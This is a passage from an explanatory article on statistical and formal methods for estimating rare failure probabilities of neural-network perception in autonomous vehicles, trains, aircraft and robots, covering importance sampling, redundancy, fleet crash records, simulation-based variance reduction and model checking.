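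That example uses an error-rate model, where the computer can set the miss rate directly. A trained detector always gives the same output for the same image, so with the network in the loop, engineers can only change how often each condition occurs. Suppose fog occurs in 1 in 1,000 approaches, and the network misses all five images in 1% of foggy approaches and never in clear weather. The crash probability is again 0.00001. If the engineers simulate fog in half of their runs, each foggy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each clear run a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 runs, about five of the 500 foggy runs crash, so the estimate is 5 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00001.

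Now suppose that, unknown to the engineers, one obstacle in 10,000 has a surface that the network never detects in any weather. The true crash probability is about 0.00011. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs includes such an obstacle, in which case the estimate stays near 0.00001, 11 times too low. If one turns up in a clear run, the estimate jumps to about 0.002, 18 times too high. Simulating more fog helped the engineers measure a danger they already knew about, but it didn't help them discover the undetected surface.

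Sound intervals are also harder to get, because the Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't apply to weighted scores. Hoeffding's inequality does, but a score here can be as high as 1.998, so after 1,000 runs the upper limit would be about 7.7 percentage points above the estimate. By comparison, 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure give an upper limit of 0.3%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

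To calculate the weights, the engineers also had to know how often fog occurs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that a reference distribution, which gives such frequencies, is rarely available in realistic testing of autonomous systems.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting keeps the real probabilities and instead makes copies of the runs that have come closest to failure. For the five-image car, it works like this:

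1. The computer simulates 1,000 approaches up to the first image. The network misses the obstacle in about 100 of them.
2. The computer saves the states of those 100 approaches and starts 1,000 new runs from them, with fresh random noise. The network misses the second image in about 100 of these.
3. The computer repeats this for the other three images and multiplies the five fractions, which gives about 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

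This takes 5,000 short pieces of simulation and gives a standard error of about 21%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million complete runs to reach the same standard error.

A saved state includes the obstacle and the weather, so splitting preserves the dependence between errors that a simple error-rate table leaves out. In the earlier example where 5% of obstacles are undetectable, the five fractions would be about 10%, 53%, 95%, and almost 100% for the last two. Their product is the correct 5%.

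The computer needs a score to decide which runs are closest to failure. For this car, the number of misses so far works well. *SCARCE* (2026) objects that designing a score "presupposes detailed knowledge of the failure geometry", and proposes learning the score from data instead. The score is hard to design for a black-box network because a detector may work normally until it receives an image it can't handle. No earlier state of the run then looks more dangerous than any other, and the computer copies the wrong runs.

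Splitting also copies only what the first runs contain. If one obstacle in 10,000 is undetectable, there is again a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 approaches includes one, and then none of the copies will either. The simulator must also add new randomness after each restart so that the copies differ. Otherwise, the network receives the same images and every copy ends the same way.

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests autonomous driving, practitioners said they already use techniques like subset simulation, a form of splitting. They named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

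### Many crashes and a wrong estimate

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied importance sampling to an error-rate model of a car that brakes automatically when the vehicle ahead stops. They took a detector trained on KITTI, a set of real traffic images, and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it found. They then fitted a small network to predict the chance of detection from the obstacle's type, position and angle, and from how much of it is hidden. In the CARLA simulator, this small network replaced the camera and the detector.

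The method finds through simulation which errors to make more common. Each round simulates 100 runs, selects the most dangerous ones, and adjusts the detection probability at each distance so that similar runs become more likely. After ten rounds, the altered detector worked almost normally at safe distances and missed the vehicle mainly where a miss could cause a crash. A final 100 runs gave the estimate.

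The researchers compared this with ordinary sampling and with a cruder version of importance sampling, in which the detector finds the vehicle half the time at every distance:

| Method | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | Not given |
| Fixed 50% detection, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed 50% detection, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
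| Learned detection probabilities | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% version caused the most crashes but gave by far the worst estimates. Its detector misses the vehicle many times even at distances where a miss does no harm. The real detector is extremely unlikely to miss that often, so these runs have weights close to zero. Most of the true crash probability comes from runs in which the detector works until the last moments, and this version hardly ever produces them.

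The standard error did not reveal this underestimate. For the 100 runs with 50% detection, it was only 18% of the estimate, compared with 76% for the learned version. An engineer who looked only at precision would have chosen an estimate that was too low by a factor of more than 10³². Using ten times as many runs raised that estimate about 18,000-fold, which is a better sign that it was unreliable.

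Nobody can check the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ by ordinary sampling. Three different ways of ranking the dangerous runs gave estimates between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the sampling seems stable. But the figure describes the small network, which draws a new error 20 times a second, independently of the others once the obstacle's type and position are known. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that it leaves out light, weather and reflections. If one vehicle in a million were undetectable throughout an approach, the crash probability would be about one in a million, or 200 million times the estimate. If a kind of vehicle never appears among 37,498 obstacles, the rule of three only shows that it is rarer than about one in 12,500.

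### Newer tests on real networks and commercial software

Importance sampling is easier when the network itself produces the randomness. Some agents choose each action at random with probabilities their network calculates, so a computer can work out exactly how likely a run is under the original network and under an altered one.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a network's internal parameters to make rare behaviour more common, and correct for the change. They evaluated the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They had a separate estimate of every probability for comparison, which the braking study lacked. The method measures the risk from the agent's own random choices, not how often the agent will meet an unusual input.

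Work on commercial driving software has concentrated on finding failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck as another vehicle moved into its lane. They ran 2,000 ordinary simulations, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a collision per simulation is about 0.15%.

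The researchers then trained two search programs to add errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. One program caused a collision in 95% of its 300 runs, but it tended to repeat similar patterns of error. The other caused nine collisions in 300 runs, with more varied and more likely errors. Both programs chose errors to cause collisions, so neither collision rate is a failure probability. The researchers also assumed a distribution for the position errors instead of measuring one or running a real perception network, so a probability calculated from these runs would depend on that assumption.

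### Errors that never appeared in the data

An error-rate model can leave out a rare danger in a simpler way, by giving it a probability of zero. TaxiNet's table has a zero for reading a left heading as "right", an error that occurred in none of 2,101 images. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3/2,101, or about 0.14%. (The earlier limit of 0.34% was higher because it shared the 5% chance of error among all 34 entries in the tables.)

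This error can make a plane already pointing left turn left again and exceed the heading limit. From the centred start used earlier, the probability of two left turns in a row is 0.000008 in the model. With an error rate of 0.14% in place of the zero, it is about 0.00012, or 15 times as high.

Păsăreanu and colleagues left such errors out of their confidence intervals after finding in a comparison that this made little difference. But that comparison was for heading violations within two movements, which nearly all come from two right turns. An extra 0.0001 from left turns barely changes their total of 0.0098.

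The effect of unobserved errors would be noticeable for a better network. Suppose the developers retrain TaxiNet and it no longer reads any of the 1,972 right headings as left. The model's probability of a heading violation within two movements falls to about 0.00013. But the table now has zero counts for two dangerous errors that could still occur, with upper limits of 0.14% and 0.15% on their rates. If both errors occurred at those rates, the probability of a violation would be about 0.0004, three times the model's estimate.

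As a network improves, more of the remaining risk comes from errors that don't occur on the test images. If one such error is enough to cause a failure, and it doesn't occur on N test images from a given situation, those images can only show that the probability of failure is below about 3/N each time the system is in that situation. For a plane that points left, 2,101 images can only show that this probability is below about one in 700, even if the model checker reports a smaller number.

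Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that engineers could prove mathematically that the network never makes certain errors. But for images, the proof would need a precise description of every picture the camera could take of the taxiway when the plane is pointing left.

### Two channels instead of one

Engineers often add a second component, or channel, that does the same job, so that the system fails only if both fail. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses.

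The result is very different if the channels have even a few failures in common. Let q be the failure probability of each channel and β the share of its failures that also affect the other. The probability that both fail is

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

For q = 0.001 and β = 1%, the shared failures contribute 10 in a million and the independent ones about 1 in a million:

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail, per million uses |
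|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |

A third channel would reduce the probability to one in a billion if all failures were independent. If 1% of failures affect all three channels, the probability stays at about 10 in a million, so the third channel barely reduces it.

Engineers need a lot of data to notice that two channels share 1% of their failures. Suppose they run both channels on 10,000 images, and each channel fails on about ten of them. They should expect 0.01 joint failures if the channels fail independently and 0.11 if 1% of failures are shared. In either case they will probably see none. To show directly that both channels fail together on fewer than one image in a million, they would need about 3 million images without a joint failure.

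### Obstacle detection for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) argues that redundant channels could make cameras safe enough for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The limit is one false report of "no obstacle" in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or around 3,400 years for a single train running continuously.

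The design has three modules, each with two channels: a neural network and a conventional image-processing program. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that there is no obstacle, so it continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

The researchers modelled a module as a Markov chain and used probabilistic model checking to get its failure probability as a formula in the two channels' error rates. Faults in the sensors and in the voting made little difference, so the formula is roughly the product of the two rates. They then calculated the rate for the whole system:

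1. They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. This figure is an example, not a measurement. They report that published error rates for either kind of channel were no lower than about 2%.
2. A module misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. They assumed that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. One module would then fail 2/24 × 0.0016 = 0.00013 times per hour, which is far above the limit. (The paper prints 0.00006 at one point, which doesn't match its own formula.)
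4. All three modules fail together 2/24 × 0.0016³ times per hour, or about 3.4 times in 10 billion hours. This is almost 300 times better than the limit.

They conclude that the design could already be certified. The conclusion depends on independence between the channels in a module and between the modules.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the two channels in a module but report no results from it. An algorithm would mark the pixels that each channel relied on, and a chi-squared test would check whether the two sets of pixels are independent. This is a doubtful measure of whether the channels fail independently. Two channels that both recognise a car on the track should both rely on the pixels that show the car, so the pixels would be related even if the channels' misses were not. Two channels could also rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object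 at dusk.

The researchers assume that the three modules' misses are independent because the modules would have different training and software. But all the cameras face the same obstacle at the same moment in the same light. If 1% of a module's misses were shared by all three, the system would fail about 1.3 times in a million hours, which is 13 times the limit. The system would meet the limit only if the modules shared no more than about one miss in 1,300.

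At most about one obstacle in 830,000 could be of a kind that all six channels miss. To show this directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test the system on about 2.5 million different obstacles, with at least one channel detecting each of them.

Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to look for types of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. Engineers would keep drawing labelled images until an overlooked type would very probably have appeared. If that type makes up a fraction p of all obstacles, they would need at least 3/p images for 95% confidence, so the rule of three also applies to this method.

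The European railway standard that the researchers cite accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they base their case on ANSI/UL 4600, which takes into account errors that a network learned in training. Redundancy can be less effective against learned errors because two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same obstacle, whereas two identical circuits rarely burn out at the same time.

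### What 271 million miles can show

Once a system is in use, engineers can count real failures instead of relying on a simulator or an error-rate table. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

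Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true rate is uncertain, and the exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 would be about 85% fewer than 58, so the record is strong evidence that the fleet had fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on those roads.

Waymo's record of 271.3 million miles can't support much smaller probabilities. If some kind of crash had never happened in those miles, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in about 90 million miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the record covers about 13.6 million hours. With no failures in that time, the upper limit would be about 2.2 failures per 10 million hours, more than twice what the freight train study allows.

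The record also combines many versions of the system. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), warns that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the current technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. If only a tenth of the miles came from the current version, and none of them included a serious crash, the upper limit for that version would be about 0.11 serious crashes per million miles, which is about half the human rate instead of 95% below it.

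Waymo argues that its cars are safe enough before it releases each version, and uses the crash record afterwards as a check. It says the record is not meant to establish this.

The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and covers cities that get little snow. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on a California freeway. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing the closure incident and another involving highway patrol cars. According to Sataua, Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. If so, none of these events would count as a crash.

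The three cars that made the same mistake at the same place also show how failures can cluster when every vehicle runs the same software. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals for crash rates as if crashes happened independently. This assumption is reasonable for scattered collisions, but a single software fault could cause many crashes in a short time, and data from years of separate crashes would give little warning of that.

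## Can the two approaches be combined?

Network-in-the-loop runs and error-rate models have different weaknesses, so combining them can help. Engineers can check a model against new data, or use many runs that need little computation to get more information from a few that need a lot. They can also calculate a model's probabilities from the network, or prove that some parts of the system work and test only the rest.

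### Does a model still fit in a new environment?

Suppose engineers have a safety bound for one environment and want to use the system in another. Peper and colleagues handle this in three steps:

1. The engineers measure the perception component's errors in the first environment and build an interval model from them.
2. PRISM calculates the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
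3. The engineers collect labelled images in the second environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals.

The third step uses Bayesian statistics to describe uncertainty about the error rates as a probability distribution. The calculation starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, then updates the distribution with the new counts. The computer draws many sets of rates from the updated distribution and counts how many sets lie inside the intervals.

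For the braking car, suppose the old model allows any detection rate from 85% to 95%. If misses are independent, the crash probability is at most 0.15⁵, or about 0.000076. Now suppose the network detects the obstacle in 180 of 200 images from a new city. The probability that the city's true detection rate is in the old model's range is about 97%. If the network had detected only 160, that probability would be about 2%.

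This gives a nested guarantee. Judging by the new images, there is a 97% probability that the car crashes in at most 0.0076% of approaches in the new city. The 97% is the confidence in the old model there, and the 0.0076% is the limit on how often the car crashes. Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit but weaken the safety bound. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies.

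In the first, a simulated agent crosses a square to reach a waypoint, whose position it can only estimate. It has 100 steps and must not hit the barriers behind the waypoint. From the far corner, the model guarantees success with a probability of at least 69%. The researchers then collected four new data sets in the same environment, where the agent always succeeded, and ten in environments that pushed its estimates off in one direction:

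| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted (10 data sets) | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because even the smallest shift in the table halved the success rate. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't be certain whether those environments were outside the model. Engineers would most need help with those cases.

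The second case study is the hill-climbing car mentioned earlier, whose network estimates its position from noisy images. The model guarantees that the car reaches the top with a probability of at least 99.91% from two starting states, but in both the car is already near the top and moving fast. By the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it would get there within four steps even at full reverse throttle, so this result provides little information about the network. The validation images also had the same level of noise as the original ones, so the case study didn't test a new environment.

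The reported probabilities of 65% to 78% are also not the probability that the safety bound holds. The waypoint model divides the square into 576 cells, and Peper and colleagues calculate a probability for each cell and report the median. They prefer the median because a few cells with little data can make the lowest value very low even when nothing has changed. But the guarantee depends on the rates fitting in every cell that affects the result. If each of the 576 cells had a 99% probability of fitting, independently of the others, the probability that all of them fit would be only 0.3%. The median is therefore better used as a warning sign than as part of a safety claim.

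When the warning sign appears, engineers know that the old bound no longer applies, but they don't know how safe the system is. They would learn more in either case if they built a new interval model from the new images.

A check of error rates also misses errors that depend on each other, so engineers should add some whole runs with the network in the loop. If the limit of 0.000076 were correct, the chance of at least one crash in 59 runs would be less than 0.5%, so a single crash would be strong evidence against the model. But 59 runs without a crash would fall far short of confirming the limit.

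### Using cheap runs to save expensive ones

Engineers can also simulate the same approaches in both a detailed simulator and a faster one. Suppose the car crashes in 30 of 1,000 approaches in the detailed simulator and 40 in the faster one, including 28 that end in a crash in both. In another 100,000 runs of the faster simulator, it crashes 4.6% of the time, compared with 4% in the first 1,000. The first 1,000 approaches were therefore slightly easier than average, so the engineers should raise the 3% estimate they got from the detailed runs.

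A method called control variates calculates by how much. Let F be the result of a detailed run and G the result of the matching cheap run, with 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With n pairs and k extra cheap runs, the estimate is

average F − β × (average G in the pairs − average G in the extra runs)

The number β sets the size of the correction. On average the bracket is zero, so for any fixed β the correction doesn't bias the estimate. The variance of the estimate is

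(Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)) / n + β² Var(G) / k

If cheap runs are plentiful, the last term is close to zero. The rest is smallest when β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G), and with this value the variance becomes

(1 − ρ²) × Var(F) / n

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Without the cheap runs, the variance would be Var(F) / n. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the variance to 1 − 0.81 = 19%, so each detailed run is worth about five ordinary ones. In the example above, β is about 0.7 and the estimate rises from 3% to about 3.4%. The correlation is about 0.8, which makes the 1,000 detailed runs worth about 2,700.

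When cheap runs are limited, the factor is 1 − ρ² × k/(n + k), as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove. This table gives the remaining variance:

| Correlation | As many extra cheap runs as pairs | Ten times as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 77% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 51% | 11% | 2% |

An error-rate model is usually a poor choice for the fast runs because it can't predict which individual runs will fail, even though PRISM can calculate its average exactly, which is as good as unlimited runs. Suppose half of all approaches are in the dark, where the car crashes 2% of the time, and the rest are in bright light, where it never crashes. Even a model with exactly these probabilities can't predict which 2% of the dark approaches will end in a crash. The correlation between its predictions and the results is only 0.1,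 so using it would reduce the variance by 1%. A simpler simulator that runs the same network on the same scenes is more likely to produce failures in the same runs.

Luo and colleagues got their best result with such a simulator. They estimated how close the car comes to another vehicle on average, using 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. With this data, the method could at most match the precision of 919 real drives, which is the total number of simulated drives.

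Correlations are often lower for events closer to a failure. In another test, Luo and colleagues used simulations in which other road users follow fixed paths to improve estimates from simulations in which they react. At intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was only about 0.43 for whether the car came within one second of a collision. According to the formula, the numbers of runs they used would reduce the variance by about 13%.

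For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in speed was 0.07, so the simulator barely helped. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching this result without a simulator would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. When those are included, the variance fell by about 6%, and about 6% more real tests would have had the same effect.

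The method can't solve the problem of very rare failures either. If none of the detailed runs fails, engineers have no data for calculating β. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance and doesn't cover the worst cases.

### Correcting simulated robot trials with real ones

The usual confidence intervals for control variates can also be too narrow, because engineers estimate the variance from the same small number of pairs. Prediction-powered inference, a related method, can give sound intervals. It averages many easily obtained predictions and adds the average difference between truth and prediction in a small sample. For example, if a robot scores 0.5 on average in 60 real trials and 0.6 in simulations of the same trials, engineers subtract 0.1 from its average score in all the simulated trials. The method amounts to control variates with β fixed at 1.

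Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. Each trial got a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The researchers combined 60 pairs of real and simulated trials with hundreds or thousands of extra simulated ones, and counted how many real trials would have given an equally narrow 90% interval without a simulator:

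| What they tested | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on a tomato, with other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Larger policy, objects in four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Larger policy, objects in three positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last row, the researchers had only removed the hardest position. The robot did well in the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between its results there. A simulator that is useful for one set of conditions can therefore be useless for a slightly different set, and engineers need real trials to find out whether it is useful for theirs.

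For a correlation of 0.72, the control-variate formula would reduce the variance by almost half, so the saving of about 25% is modest. Part of the difference comes from requiring a sound interval. When Badithela and colleagues compared the methods using two versions of a simulator, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated trials grew.

More simulated trials narrow the sound interval only up to a point, because its width also depends on how well the 60 pairs measure the correction. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on testing robots at delicate tasks, allows for this. It pairs real trials with a Gaussian-splatting simulator, calculates one interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, and adds them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the correction, which has far less data.

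The guarantee also requires the paired and the extra trials to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues didn't have enough 3D models of real objects for this, so most of their extra trials used objects from a public library, excluding types with no real counterpart. If the library's objects were easier to pick up and raised the simulated score by 0.05, the final estimate would be 0.05 too high. The pairs wouldn't reveal the error, since they contain none of the library's objects.

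### Building a model from the network itself

The models described so far use error rates that engineers measured. If a network receives a few numbers instead of an image, engineers can use a program to prove what it does over a whole range of inputs. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. Its network gives a pilot one of nine instructions on whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, based on the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, and the time until they are close horizontally.

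The researchers divided the possible inputs into cells. For each cell, a verification program found every instruction that the network might give in it. If it found more than one, the program split the cell into smaller ones, down to a minimum size. The researchers then worked backwards through time, as in other probabilistic model checking, but always assumed the most dangerous instruction possible in a cell and the most dangerous cell the aircraft could reach next.

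These assumptions make the result conservative, and in large cells they make it useless. The researchers first tried a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at a fixed speed. They calculated a limit on the probability that two aircraft 40 seconds apart come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other:

| Number of cells | Computing time | Limit on the probability |
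|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 37% |
| 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 3.1% |
| 12 million | 1 hour 46 minutes | 2.7% |

Every row used the same network, so the rows differ only in how conservative the analysis was. The limit for the full problem was 6.05%, and calculating it took about ten days on nine processor cores. This probability is high, partly because the researchers assumed that aircraft often accelerate in the wrong direction after an instruction.

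Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from various starting states, which gave somewhat lower probabilities with a similar pattern. Simulations from selected states can miss a worse one, while the 6.05% limit covers every state in the model at 40 seconds. The method used to calculate that limit doesn't extend to camera images, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

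A network that generates text makes this kind of model easier to build, because it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or other unit of its output). After each choice, the token becomes part of the next input. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used these probabilities to build Markov chains for a small network that plans how to manufacture a part:

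1. The computer gives the network a description of the part and reads off the probability of every possible first token.
2. It adds a state to the chain for each token with a probability of at least 0.5%, and adds up the probability of the others as "pruned".
3. It repeats this for each new state until the plan ends. It also prunes a path if its total probability falls below one in 10,000 or if it gets too long.
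4. PRISM calculates the probability that the network produces a complete, well-formed plan.

Every path in the chain has its exact probability, so PRISM's figure is a lower bound on the true probability of a well-formed plan. Adding the total probability of the pruned paths gives an upper bound, which covers the case where all of them would have led to well-formed plans. These bounds have no sampling error, so they need no confidence level.

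The researchers built 37,554 chains, one for each test part and each of eight versions of the network. The versions differed in how much of the data they learned from. The table compares three of them. Accuracy is the share of parts for which the network gives the expected plan when it always picks the most probable token:

| Share of data used for training | Accuracy | Average range for a well-formed plan |
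|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 to 0.991 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 to 1.000 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 to 1.000 |

The last two versions are equally accurate, but the chains show that the first of these may produce something else more often when it samples tokens. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the range is too wide to be informative. The ranges are also averages over many parts, so the limit for an individual part may be below 0.974.

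Pruning matters more when engineers look for violations. A plan should shape the part first, then refine it, then finish the surface. None of the retained paths of the best version broke this order. But pruning removed an average of 2.6% of the probability, so engineers can only conclude that the network breaks the order at most 2.6% of the time on average. Spieker and colleagues note that finding no violation in the chain doesn't prove there is none.

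Sampling could answer the same question. If 974 of 1,000 sampled plans for a part were well formed, the 95% interval would be about 96.2% to 98.3%, slightly narrower than a range from 97.4% to 100%. But sampling the plans takes thousands of calls to the network, while the chains for the best version had only 18 states on average.

The advantage disappears for less predictable networks. The researchers also tested an 87-million-parameter network that writes chemical formulas from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took almost nine minutes to build and check. In the same time, engineers could sample many formulas. Spieker and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

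### Proving some parts and testing the rest

Engineers can also divide the system into parts and use a different kind of evidence for each. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this with contracts, which state what a part must do and under which conditions. For a car with automatic brakes, one contract requires the perception component to estimate the distance accurately, another requires the controller to brake when the distance is too short, and a third requires the car to then slow down. Engineers support each contract with a proof, simulated runs or an assumption, and the program combines the contracts into a claim about the whole car.

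The car in their example has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three estimates. The makers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. If two of the estimates are accurate, the median is too, because it can't lie outside the range between them. The researchers proved this in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof covers the 35% of scenes in which both guarantees apply, so the program can use all its testing time on the other 65%.

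The program combines the parts by adding their failure probabilities. If perception fails in at most 5% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%, at least one of them fails in at most 6%. This bound holds however the failures depend on each other, whereas multiplying probabilities, which makes redundant channels look very safe, is valid only if the channels fail independently.

Vin and colleagues compared the method with testing alone, using eight hours of simulation in each case. The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind:

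| System | Scenes that needed no tests | Lower limit on safety, tests only | Lower limit, tests and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the drone, the limit on the failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, about what one would expect if only 47% of scenes need tests. The car's result is harder to explain, because fifteen minutes of testing with proofs gave a better limit than eight hours without them, and saving a third of the tests can't account for that. One possible reason is that the simulated sensors sometimes broke the makers' guarantees. Plain testing would count the resulting failures, but the proof assumes they never happen.

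Neither example has a trained detector in the loop. Vin and colleagues simulate every sensor by adding random errors to the true value, with a small amount of noise for the car's camera. The tests therefore run an error model, and the limits apply to that model. A team could replace the error model with a real network without changing the rest of the argument, though the runs would take longer. If the team later retrained the network, it could keep the proofs about the controller and the median.

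Writing the proofs used to be a large part of the work. The researchers wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, a similarly complex system, the AI program Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof the same way, so engineers don't have to trust the AI, but they still have to check that the contracts describe what they want and that the assumptions are true.
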